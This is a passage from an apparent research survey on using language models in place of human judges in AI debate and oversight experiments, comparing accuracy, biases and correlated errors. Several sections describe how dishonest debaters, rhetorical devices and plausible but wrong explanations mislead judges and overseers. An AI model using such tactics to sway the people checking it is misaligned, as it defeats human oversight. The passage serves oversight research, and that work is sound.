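As with feature descriptions, researchers who run debate experiments usually know the right answers, so they can measure how often a judge chooses correctly. But a language model standing in for human judges has to be wrong as often as people are, preferably on the same questions.

### Why researchers use weaker models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* whether weaker models can assess the answers of stronger ones. They hoped the results would tell them something about how people would judge much more capable AI systems. Researchers can also widen or narrow the capability gap by swapping the judge model, which is hard to do with human judges.

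The analogy between small models and human judges is imperfect because they are weak in different ways. A small model processes the whole transcript and doesn't defend a position out of pride, but it may lose track of an argument that a careful person could follow. It was also trained on much the same text as the debaters, so it may share their errors. People form their beliefs in other ways and hold some of them stubbornly.

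Whether a model judges debates as a person would doesn't matter if the finished system will use a model as its judge. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate as a way of labelling answers for training, partly because human labels are expensive. But once a system is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this is closer to consultancy than to debate.

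### Early experiments

Michael and colleagues used only human judges. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were about equally accurate in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for debate to make a difference. They also found that in a third of the mistakes in human debates, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. Later experiments mostly fixed the number of rounds, so their judges, human or model, could not stop early.

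Khan and colleagues used the same collection of questions about science fiction stories and again hid the stories from the judges. The debaters, copies of GPT-4 Turbo, could quote passages, and a program checked the quotations. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations.

| Help given to the judge | People correct | Model judges correct |
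|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

As in the survey experiments, the model judges reproduced the order of the conditions but not the sizes of the effects. Both people and models were most accurate with debate, but its advantage over consultancy was 10 percentage points for people and 22 for models. Consultancy raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the models' by only 6. A researcher who used only model judges would have reported that consultancy hardly helps, although it gave people nearly two thirds of the benefit of debate.

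Human and model judges also responded similarly to more skillful arguments. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, model judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Michael and colleagues had seen the same pattern in human judges when comparing GPT-4 with human debaters, who were more skilled.

Kenton and colleagues used only model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. Debate could even reduce accuracy if the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

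Results from an experiment with no human judges can be hard to interpret. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the only judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favored the second speaker. People might also favor the second speaker, who has the last word, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

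### COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the study of COVID-19 claims mentioned earlier, used both human and model judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

The judges assessed claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness". They gave an answer and a confidence rating, read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, and answered again. They could question the debaters or consultant between rounds. GPT-4o could cite web pages, some reliable and some not, but the judges had to rely on what it told them. The researchers analyzed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

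| Human judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, did the most harm to mainstream judges. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for skeptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust an AI adviser.

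Consultancy also made the judges' confidence less accurate. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate. In consultancy they worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, further above the 0.25 that judges would have scored by always saying 50%.

The ten-point difference between debate and consultancy is less reliable than the seven-point gain from debate. The judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then kept 51 of the 68 for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more practiced and careful group. They started only slightly more accurate, so they probably did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may have read arguments more closely.

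The researchers then repeated the sessions with model judges. For the persona-based judges, they gave GPT-4o each human participant's age, education, politics and other details, along with the participant's answers to yes-or-no questions about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
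| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Every type of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Qwen, a small open model, showed the largest difference, at 19 points.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o became more accurate when it imitated people who were right 70% of the time, half of them skeptics. The improvement may come from stricter rules about evidence in the prompts and have little to do with the personas. The persona-based judges were told to count evidence as verified only if it came with a web address, to challenge claims without proper citations, and to note significant unsupported claims before reaching a verdict. The plain judge's instructions were less strict about evidence. Giving the plain judge the same rules would settle this, but Rahman and colleagues did not report such a test.

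They also checked whether their findings extended to claims about climate change, but only with model judges. The climate results are therefore evidence about human judges only to the extent that models resembled people in the COVID-19 study.

### Equal accuracy and different verdicts

People and the plain GPT-4o judge were almost equally accurate, at 70.1% and 69.8%. Two judges with accuracies *a* and *b* who make their mistakes independently agree with probability

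*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*),

because on a true-or-false question they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Here that gives 0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 = 0.58. They actually agreed 67.9% of the time, ten points more than independent judges would and far below the 99.7% that two judges with these accuracies could reach.

The same figures show roughly how many mistakes they shared, assuming that both accuracies describe the same sessions:

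| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 54% | 16% |
| **Person wrong** | 16% | 14% |

GPT-4o made only about 47% of the mistakes that people made. Someone using it to find claims that people get wrong after a debate would miss more than half of them, and more than half of the claims it flagged would be ones that people had judged correctly. Some of the shared mistakes may also have occurred only because a few claims were hard for everyone.

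Personas did not make the judges' verdicts more like people's. In debate, the persona-based judges agreed with the people they imitated 66.1% of the time, slightly less than the plain judge did. They were also more accurate than the plain judge, and judges with that accuracy would have agreed with people about 61% of the time even if their verdicts were independent. Agreement beyond chance therefore fell from ten percentage points with the plain judge to five with the persona-based judges.

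In consultancy, by contrast, the persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. A judge who hears only one side has to think of the objections, so the judge's own beliefs may matter more than in a debate, where an opponent raises the objections.

Rahman and colleagues did not report how often two people agreed about the same debate. If that figure were also around 68%, GPT-4o would predict one person's verdict as well as another person's verdict does. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement is due to the model.

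### Unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues published their comparison in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic airliners, mirror-image molecules and the 3D printing of organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. (The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no experts in the fields checked them.)

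The study included 507 people recruited online, each of whom saw one debate or consultancy. They first answered a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

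Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to a wrong one. Their confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than in the debate group.

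The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the main debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before a group discussion. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of about ten points is therefore a safer estimate, not far from the seven points in the COVID-19 study.

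Another group answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology after the debate. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. If it held up, it would be encouraging, since it would mean that people had learned something general.

### Two obstacles to simulating these people

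Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to five commercial models released in 2024 or 2025. The models judged the debates first without an assigned belief, and then with a sentence in the prompt that assigned them a true or false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate. The figures for people come from the main debate group, whose beliefs were not assigned.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True general belief | False general belief |
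|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

One obstacle, shown in the left-hand column, is that models without an assigned belief could already answer most of the questions correctly. A judge that starts at 92% can't gain 16 points. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Newer models could probably answer even more of the questions, so this obstacle is likely to grow.

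Assigning a false belief removes the knowledge, but the models then seldom gave the belief up. In the false-belief group, 36 of 45 people chose the wrong statement before the debate, and 13 of those 36 (36%) then corrected themselves. The models corrected between 4% (GPT-5.2) and 26% (GPT-4o) of their wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 also abandoned more than four fifths of the few right answers they had started with, so they were wrong more often after reading both sides than before.

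The models were wrong about supersonic aircraft because their prompts told them to be, whereas people who are wrong about the subject have mostly never thought about it and can be persuaded by a few good arguments. The prompt instructed each judge to respond "authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions" and not to rely on general knowledge, but also allowed it to change its position if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that kept its belief may have been following the more emphatic instruction.

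The models also applied their assigned beliefs too consistently. Their first answers to the specific questions matched the assigned general belief 87% of the time, whereas people's answers matched their own general beliefs 67% of the time. Similarly, the simulated survey respondents' answers were too predictable from a few facts about each person.

Two of the five models improved significantly when results for true and false beliefs were averaged. GPT-4o went from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of about ten points was almost the same as the pooled human gain, and, like people, it improved in both belief groups. A researcher who used only that model would have reached the right conclusion about debate, even though its accuracy with a false belief was less than half that of people. But one who used only Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash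 would have found no significant benefit, and researchers could not tell which model to trust without the human results.

Smaller models were no better as judges when Carro and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their accuracy before debate was lower, at 68% to 74%, and it fell further after debate for all three, though only Gemma's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second, so its answers depended largely on the order of the arguments.

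The researchers also tried to give these three models more deeply held beliefs by changing their internal activations. They found directions in the activations that corresponded to characters such as an astronomer or a person afraid of flying, and kept the activations from falling below a set level along those directions. On its own, this worked less well than stating the belief in the prompt. Combining it with a stated belief and a demographic persona produced the intended first answers 79% of the time, but debate still did not significantly improve accuracy.

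Hiding information from the judge, as Khan and colleagues did with the stories, avoids both obstacles. A model that has not read a story starts near 50% without being told to believe something false. However, this only simulates a judge who lacks information, and many of the people debate is supposed to help hold false beliefs, which are harder to simulate.

### Voting and group discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted 216 of the human judges into groups of three who had seen the same debate and took a majority vote. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

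If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

For the pooled accuracy after debate, *p* = 0.586, this gives 63%, almost exactly the voting groups' accuracy. People evidently made fairly independent mistakes, which makes voting useful.

One debate experiment used panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with two copies assigned one belief and the third assigned the other. After debate, the majority was right 95.5% of the time when two copies had the true belief and 12.1% of the time when two had the false one, so the vote mostly reflected which belief the researchers had assigned to more copies. Averaged over both kinds of panel, accuracy did not rise significantly (from 50.5% to 53.8%), and panels of seven did not do significantly better.

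A researcher testing whether discussion makes judges more accurate would conclude that it doesn't, whether the judges were people or copies of Claude. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after), although they became more confident. The accuracy of three copies of Claude went from 50.5% to 50.0%.

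Other discussion formats did change the models' accuracy. Requiring three copies of Claude to agree lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%, because a copy with the right answer often switched to the majority's answer. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas. Carro and colleagues did not require human groups to agree, nor did they vary the groups' diversity, so there are no human results yet to compare with these.

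Human judges and Claude also differed in how their confidence related to accuracy. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, against 61% for everyone in the groups examined, so an overseer could reasonably rely on confident verdicts and have the rest checked. Claude's confidence depended mainly on whether an answer fitted its assigned belief, so copies with a false belief were less confident when they were right. A trial on Claude would therefore have led researchers to disregard confidence, even though it helps identify which human verdicts are more likely to be right.

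### Why the two studies disagree

In the COVID-19 study, every type of judge did better with debate than with consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' study, people benefited from debate and most models did not. The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | COVID-19, on which many people have firm views | Ten little-known technologies |
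| Sources | Debaters could cite web pages that judges couldn't open | None supplied |
| Human judges in debate | 51 selected people, about nine debates each | One debate each |
| Model beliefs | A real person's background and survey answers | Usually one sentence, true or false |
| Model judges in consultancy | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Sonnet 4 |

The researchers disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues' main result for models compares debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues mostly compare each model's accuracy before and after debate. Debate can lower a model's accuracy but still leave it higher than consultancy does. Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief started at about 85% in both conditions and finished at 78.9% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 19 points higher with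 debate than with consultancy on COVID-19. In Carro and colleagues' study, its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 58.6% after debates about technology. These results are compatible because Carro and colleagues did not test Qwen in consultancy, where it might have done even worse.

Access to sources probably explains much of the rest. GPT-4o was also a judge in both studies. Without an assigned belief or persona, it was right about 85% of the time after debates about technology but only 69.8% of the time after debates about COVID-19. The COVID-19 claims were evidently harder for it, so the web pages that the debaters cited could help it more. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This fits the large gains that Khan and colleagues found when judges couldn't see the stories being debated. It also fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate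 helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The way the researchers induced false beliefs better explains why models with those beliefs improved so little. A lack of new information can't explain it, since the models had plenty of room to improve. A judge with a persona based on a skeptic's survey answers could still weigh arguments about whether pregnant women face a higher risk from the virus, because those answers don't settle the question. In Carro and colleagues' study, the assigned belief almost dictated the answer. For example, a judge who must believe that supersonic airliners never existed can hardly accept that the United States banned them from flying passengers.

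The topics and the human judges seem to matter less. People gained about seven points on a subject they had firm views about and about ten on subjects they hardly knew, a small difference given the size of the studies. Rahman and colleagues selected careful judges, which may have raised their human results but can't have affected the models' results.

No one has yet changed these features one at a time. Much of the work would need no new participants. Researchers could give web sources to the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study, or replace the personas in the COVID-19 study with one-sentence beliefs, and see whether the model judges' results changed.

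## Judge biases that a human study would and would not catch

Comparing model judges with people can reveal a bias only if one group has it and the other doesn't. Suppose judges must choose between a short, correct argument and a long, wrong one. If only models favor length, they will pick the wrong argument more often than people do, and a human study will reveal the problem. If people favor length too, both groups will pick the wrong argument, and their agreement will look like evidence that the models are good judges. If only people favor length, a study with only simulated judges will fail to show that long, wrong arguments mislead people.

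### Biases that people lack

Language models may favor text they wrote. This *self-preference* matters in studies of explanations and debates, where researchers often use the same model to write and judge the texts. Human participants normally wrote none of the texts, so their ratings provide a neutral comparison. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared model scores with human ratings and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own writing too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

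Some self-preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that when stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were often better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge itself had answered badly.

Even that remainder may have little to do with authorship. A model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at judging answers to it, and will then sometimes pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured self-preference as

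*s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(another model's wrong answer),

where *s* is the probability that the judge chooses that answer over a better one. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance on average, but only 0.3 points remained after subtracting the figure for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62%, and 19 points remained. Over 37,448 comparisons, the subtraction removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

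A human study would show that such a judge disagrees with people, but it wouldn't show why. The swap does that without any participants.

Model judges also react strongly to formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with answers in markdown, the simple code chatbots use for headings and bullet points. Four of five model judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time. The human figure is rough, but the gap is large enough that researchers comparing a bulleted explanation with a paragraph should first put both in the same format.

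Inconsistency is a less clear case. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. It measured agreement between runs using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. When the models checked summaries for factual errors, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. When they compared pairs of chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen3 reached the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. In a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items, but that check used different tasks and only two runs.

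People contradict themselves too, but Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks don't record whether human raters would give the same answer twice, so nobody can say whether these models are less consistent than the people they replace. Turning off the randomness makes Qwen3 repeat its answers but doesn't make them more accurate. Its accuracy on the summaries was 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for a typical single run with randomness on and 80.6% for a majority vote over three runs.

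The closest evidence on explanations comes from law. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages selected from a case justified a prediction about how the European Court of Human Rights would rule. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). The expert's judgments were stable, while the models often disagreed about the same document. The study used only 30 documents, so the exact figures mean little.

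### Biases that people share

Researchers usually defend a model judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) calls this an appeal to *convergent validity*, the idea that a new measure is acceptable if it agrees with one researchers already trust. The paper objects that the human ratings may not deserve that trust.

A small calculation shows how badly this can go. Suppose a person's rating of an explanation is

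rating = *Q* + *L* + *E*,

where *Q* is the explanation's quality, *L* its length and *E* random noise, all independent and with a standard deviation of 1. A model judge that responds only to quality will correlate with the human ratings at 1/√3, or 0.58. A judge that responds to quality and length equally will correlate at 2/√6, or 0.82. A researcher who chooses the judge that agrees best with people will choose the one that rewards padding.

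Model judges reward length. In *Play Favorites*, their ratings rose with length on every quality they scored. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates how easily researchers can miss this bias by building it into simulated ratings of language learners' requests. The model scores passed every earlier check, including one for agreement with human scores, and the bias appeared only when the difference between model and human scores was plotted against length. However, that plot shows only how much more models reward length than people do, so it is flat if people reward length by the same amount.

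To find a shared bias, researchers need a standard of truth that doesn't come from anybody's ratings. Debates with known answers provide one.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device meant to exploit a bias, sometimes to support the right suspect and sometimes the wrong one. The table shows how far each device shifted verdicts toward the side that used it.

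| Device | Shift in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring (getting judges to rely too much on early information) | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Technical jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacious reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single device had a statistically significant effect. About a quarter as many people saw each one, so its interval is about twice as wide as the pooled one. The study is good evidence that rhetoric sways human judges, but weak evidence about length or jargon in particular. The 8.6-point shift is about as large as the seven to ten points that people gained from debate in the experiments on COVID-19 and unfamiliar technologies, so if only the dishonest debater used such devices, they might cancel much of the benefit.

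Before recruiting anyone, the researchers had six language models judge the debates. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and moved none away. Using models as a pilot was sensible, and the debates that passed did sway people. But the study can't show whether people or models are easier to sway, because the researchers had selected the debates for their effect on models. It also can't show how well the screening worked, because no people judged the rejected debates, including any that would have fooled people but none of the models.

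The 88 people who could say afterward which side was biased had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the bias may have protected them. But they answered this question after giving their verdict, so people who had rejected a side may instead have been quicker to call it biased.

Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side went first may have been easier. Models have order biases too, though not always in the same direction. Gemma 3 4B favored the first speaker and Claude 3.5 Haiku the second. Researchers can control for order bias in both people and models by running every debate in both orders.

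The evidence on how technical language affects model judges comes from *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which changed the surface of answers but not their substance. Adding a few scholarly terms or some padding changed some of the scores that seven model judges gave. Human raters confirmed that these two changes did not affect the quality of the answers, so people may ignore small amounts of jargon or padding that models react to. The devices in the detective debates were presumably heavier.

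### Plausible explanations

A more serious worry for interpretability is that judges will accept any explanation that sounds reasonable. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using questions about images such as charts and medical scans. Fourteen models had to accept or reject a proposed answer, with or without an explanation supporting it. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong.

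| | No explanation | Short justification | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

Explanations made the judges reject fewer answers, both correct and incorrect. The gain from accepting more correct answers nearly offset the loss from accepting more wrong ones, so average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the judges were accepting more wrong answers.

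Signal detection theory separates the two things that changed or might have changed. With *w* as the share of wrong answers rejected and *c* as the share of correct answers rejected,

discrimination = *z*(*w*) − *z*(*c*) and strictness = ½[*z*(*w*) + *z*(*c*)],

where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Applied to the averages in the table, discrimination goes from 0.54 without explanations to 0.61 with short justifications, which is hardly a change. Strictness drops from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges could tell right from wrong about as well as before, but had become much easier to please.

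Plain justifications lowered judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, and arguments written with 41 different persuasion techniques lowered it by about the same amount (12.5). Judges became slightly stricter when empty filler replaced the explanation, so they were evidently responding to the support for the particular answer. Two of the fourteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a second set of questions.

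Cai and colleagues had no people judge the answers. But the 28 volunteers who tried to predict a chatbot's answers became much more confident and hardly more accurate after reading its explanations, which suggests that people share the weakness. If so, checking a model judge against human readers would not reveal the weakness.

A plausible explanation can also support a correct answer and still be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. *C2-Faith* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It took sound chains of reasoning and either replaced a step with one that didn't follow or deleted some steps. Model judges were much worse at locating a bad step than at detecting that there was one, and they consistently overrated the completeness of chains with missing steps.

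Even this tests only whether the written steps support the answer, and a model may write good steps that played no part in its answer. Neither a person nor a model can discover that by reading. A researcher has to change the input or the model's internal activations and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Comparing readers is therefore unlikely to expose a bias toward plausible explanations over faithful ones.

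### Biases that models lack

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to directly compare people and models as judges of argument quality. In it, 505 Americans used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as "people have always done it this way". Different participants received different accounts of who had written the comments.

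| Stated author | Average human rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None given | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human help | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI help | 3.37 |

People rated the sound comments about the same (3.84 on average) whatever the label. So believing that a human had written a comment mainly raised the ratings of the bad ones. People who saw the two most favorable labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

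GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels. Their average ratings of the fallacious comments were 2.68, 2.35 and 2.19, and no two labels produced significantly different ratings. Without labels, people's average rating falls within the models' range, so a researcher who compared them only on unlabelled comments would think the models were good substitutes. But adding "written by a human" changes people's ratings by nearly a full point and barely changes the models'. Labels could also affect human judges more than model judges in a debate experiment that compares human debaters with AI debaters, if the judges know which is which.

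People were also relatively lenient toward hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while the models were relatively lenient toward appeals to nature and tradition.

Other studies have found that labels do affect models. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites one in which both people and model judges trusted identical text more when it was labelled as human-written. Xu and colleagues found that some scores changed when a prefix attributed an answer to GPT-4 or GPT-2, or when a note said that most reviewers had liked or disliked it. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task and the model. That seems right, since asking how far to trust a text invites a judge to consider its author, while asking whether an argument is valid doesn't. The effect is more consistent in people. In two experiments in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*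 (Sun, 2025), people trusted health information more when it was labelled as human-written, even though they trusted the text a model had actually written more than the text a human had written.

Expectations can have a similar influence. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflected what they had been led to expect more than how the models performed. A stand-in that sees only the finished output isn't given those expectations, so its ratings would not reflect them. Performance may have mattered more than it appeared to, though, because it was hard to measure in this study. The model judge's scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.58 for generated images but only 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for invented acronyms.

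Human judges also get tired and defer to the model they are checking. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites experiments in which human assessors who saw a model's answer first tended to conform to it, even when it was demonstrably wrong, and adds that checking turns into passive agreement as assessors get tired. This is a serious problem for oversight, because a person who approves an AI system's decisions all day is in the same position. A language model standing in for that person, with a fresh session for each case, will judge the four-hundredth case as carefully as the first, so the study will make the oversight look safer than it is.

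*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that people tend to merge their judgments of someone's competence, kindness and integrity into one general impression, while models kept the three separate, much as a psychology textbook does. If people judge explanations the same way, a reader who likes an explanation will rate it clear, useful and trustworthy on a questionnaire, while a simulated reader might rate the three qualities more independently than any real group of readers would. The difference is one of degree, though, since Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which model judges mixed up qualities such as fluency and relevance.

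### Why a panel of models may not help

Letting several judges vote works well against individual bias when they make different mistakes, as the people who judged debates about unfamiliar technologies mostly did.

Language models overlap much more. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With *ρ* at zero, nine judges are worth nine. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2. More judges would hardly help, because the formula can't exceed 1/*ρ*, here about 2.6, however large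 the panel.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on this dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

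Better models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors in a panel of small open models had an average correlation of only about 0.2, but the panel was much less accurate.

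Ignoring the overlap can also produce false findings. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of responses. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of repeated samples, while treating the pairs as the unit of analysis gave one in 52%.

Judges with quite different designs can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch studied Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning. They gave three ordinary language models the 84 cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong. These models repeated Jev's answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may come from conventions that the human raters followed but the models were never told about.

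A panel can still reduce problems peculiar to one model or one run, such as self-preference or random changes of verdict. Mixing strong and weak models also sometimes helps, since their errors overlap less. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the combined vote was less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

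Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same three datasets, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favors people because the majority of human raters defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct and a model that avoided it was marked wrong.

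## How to test a stand-in and combine it with human data

Researchers usually defend a stand-in by reporting how often it agrees with people, but a stand-in with high agreement can still get a study's result wrong. Suppose 100 people read explanation A and 60 find it helpful, while another 100 read explanation B and 65 find it helpful. A model gives the same answers as these readers, except that it answers "yes" for ten readers of A who said "no". It matches 95% of the 200 answers, but its totals are 70 for A and 65 for B, so a researcher who relied on it would choose the wrong explanation.

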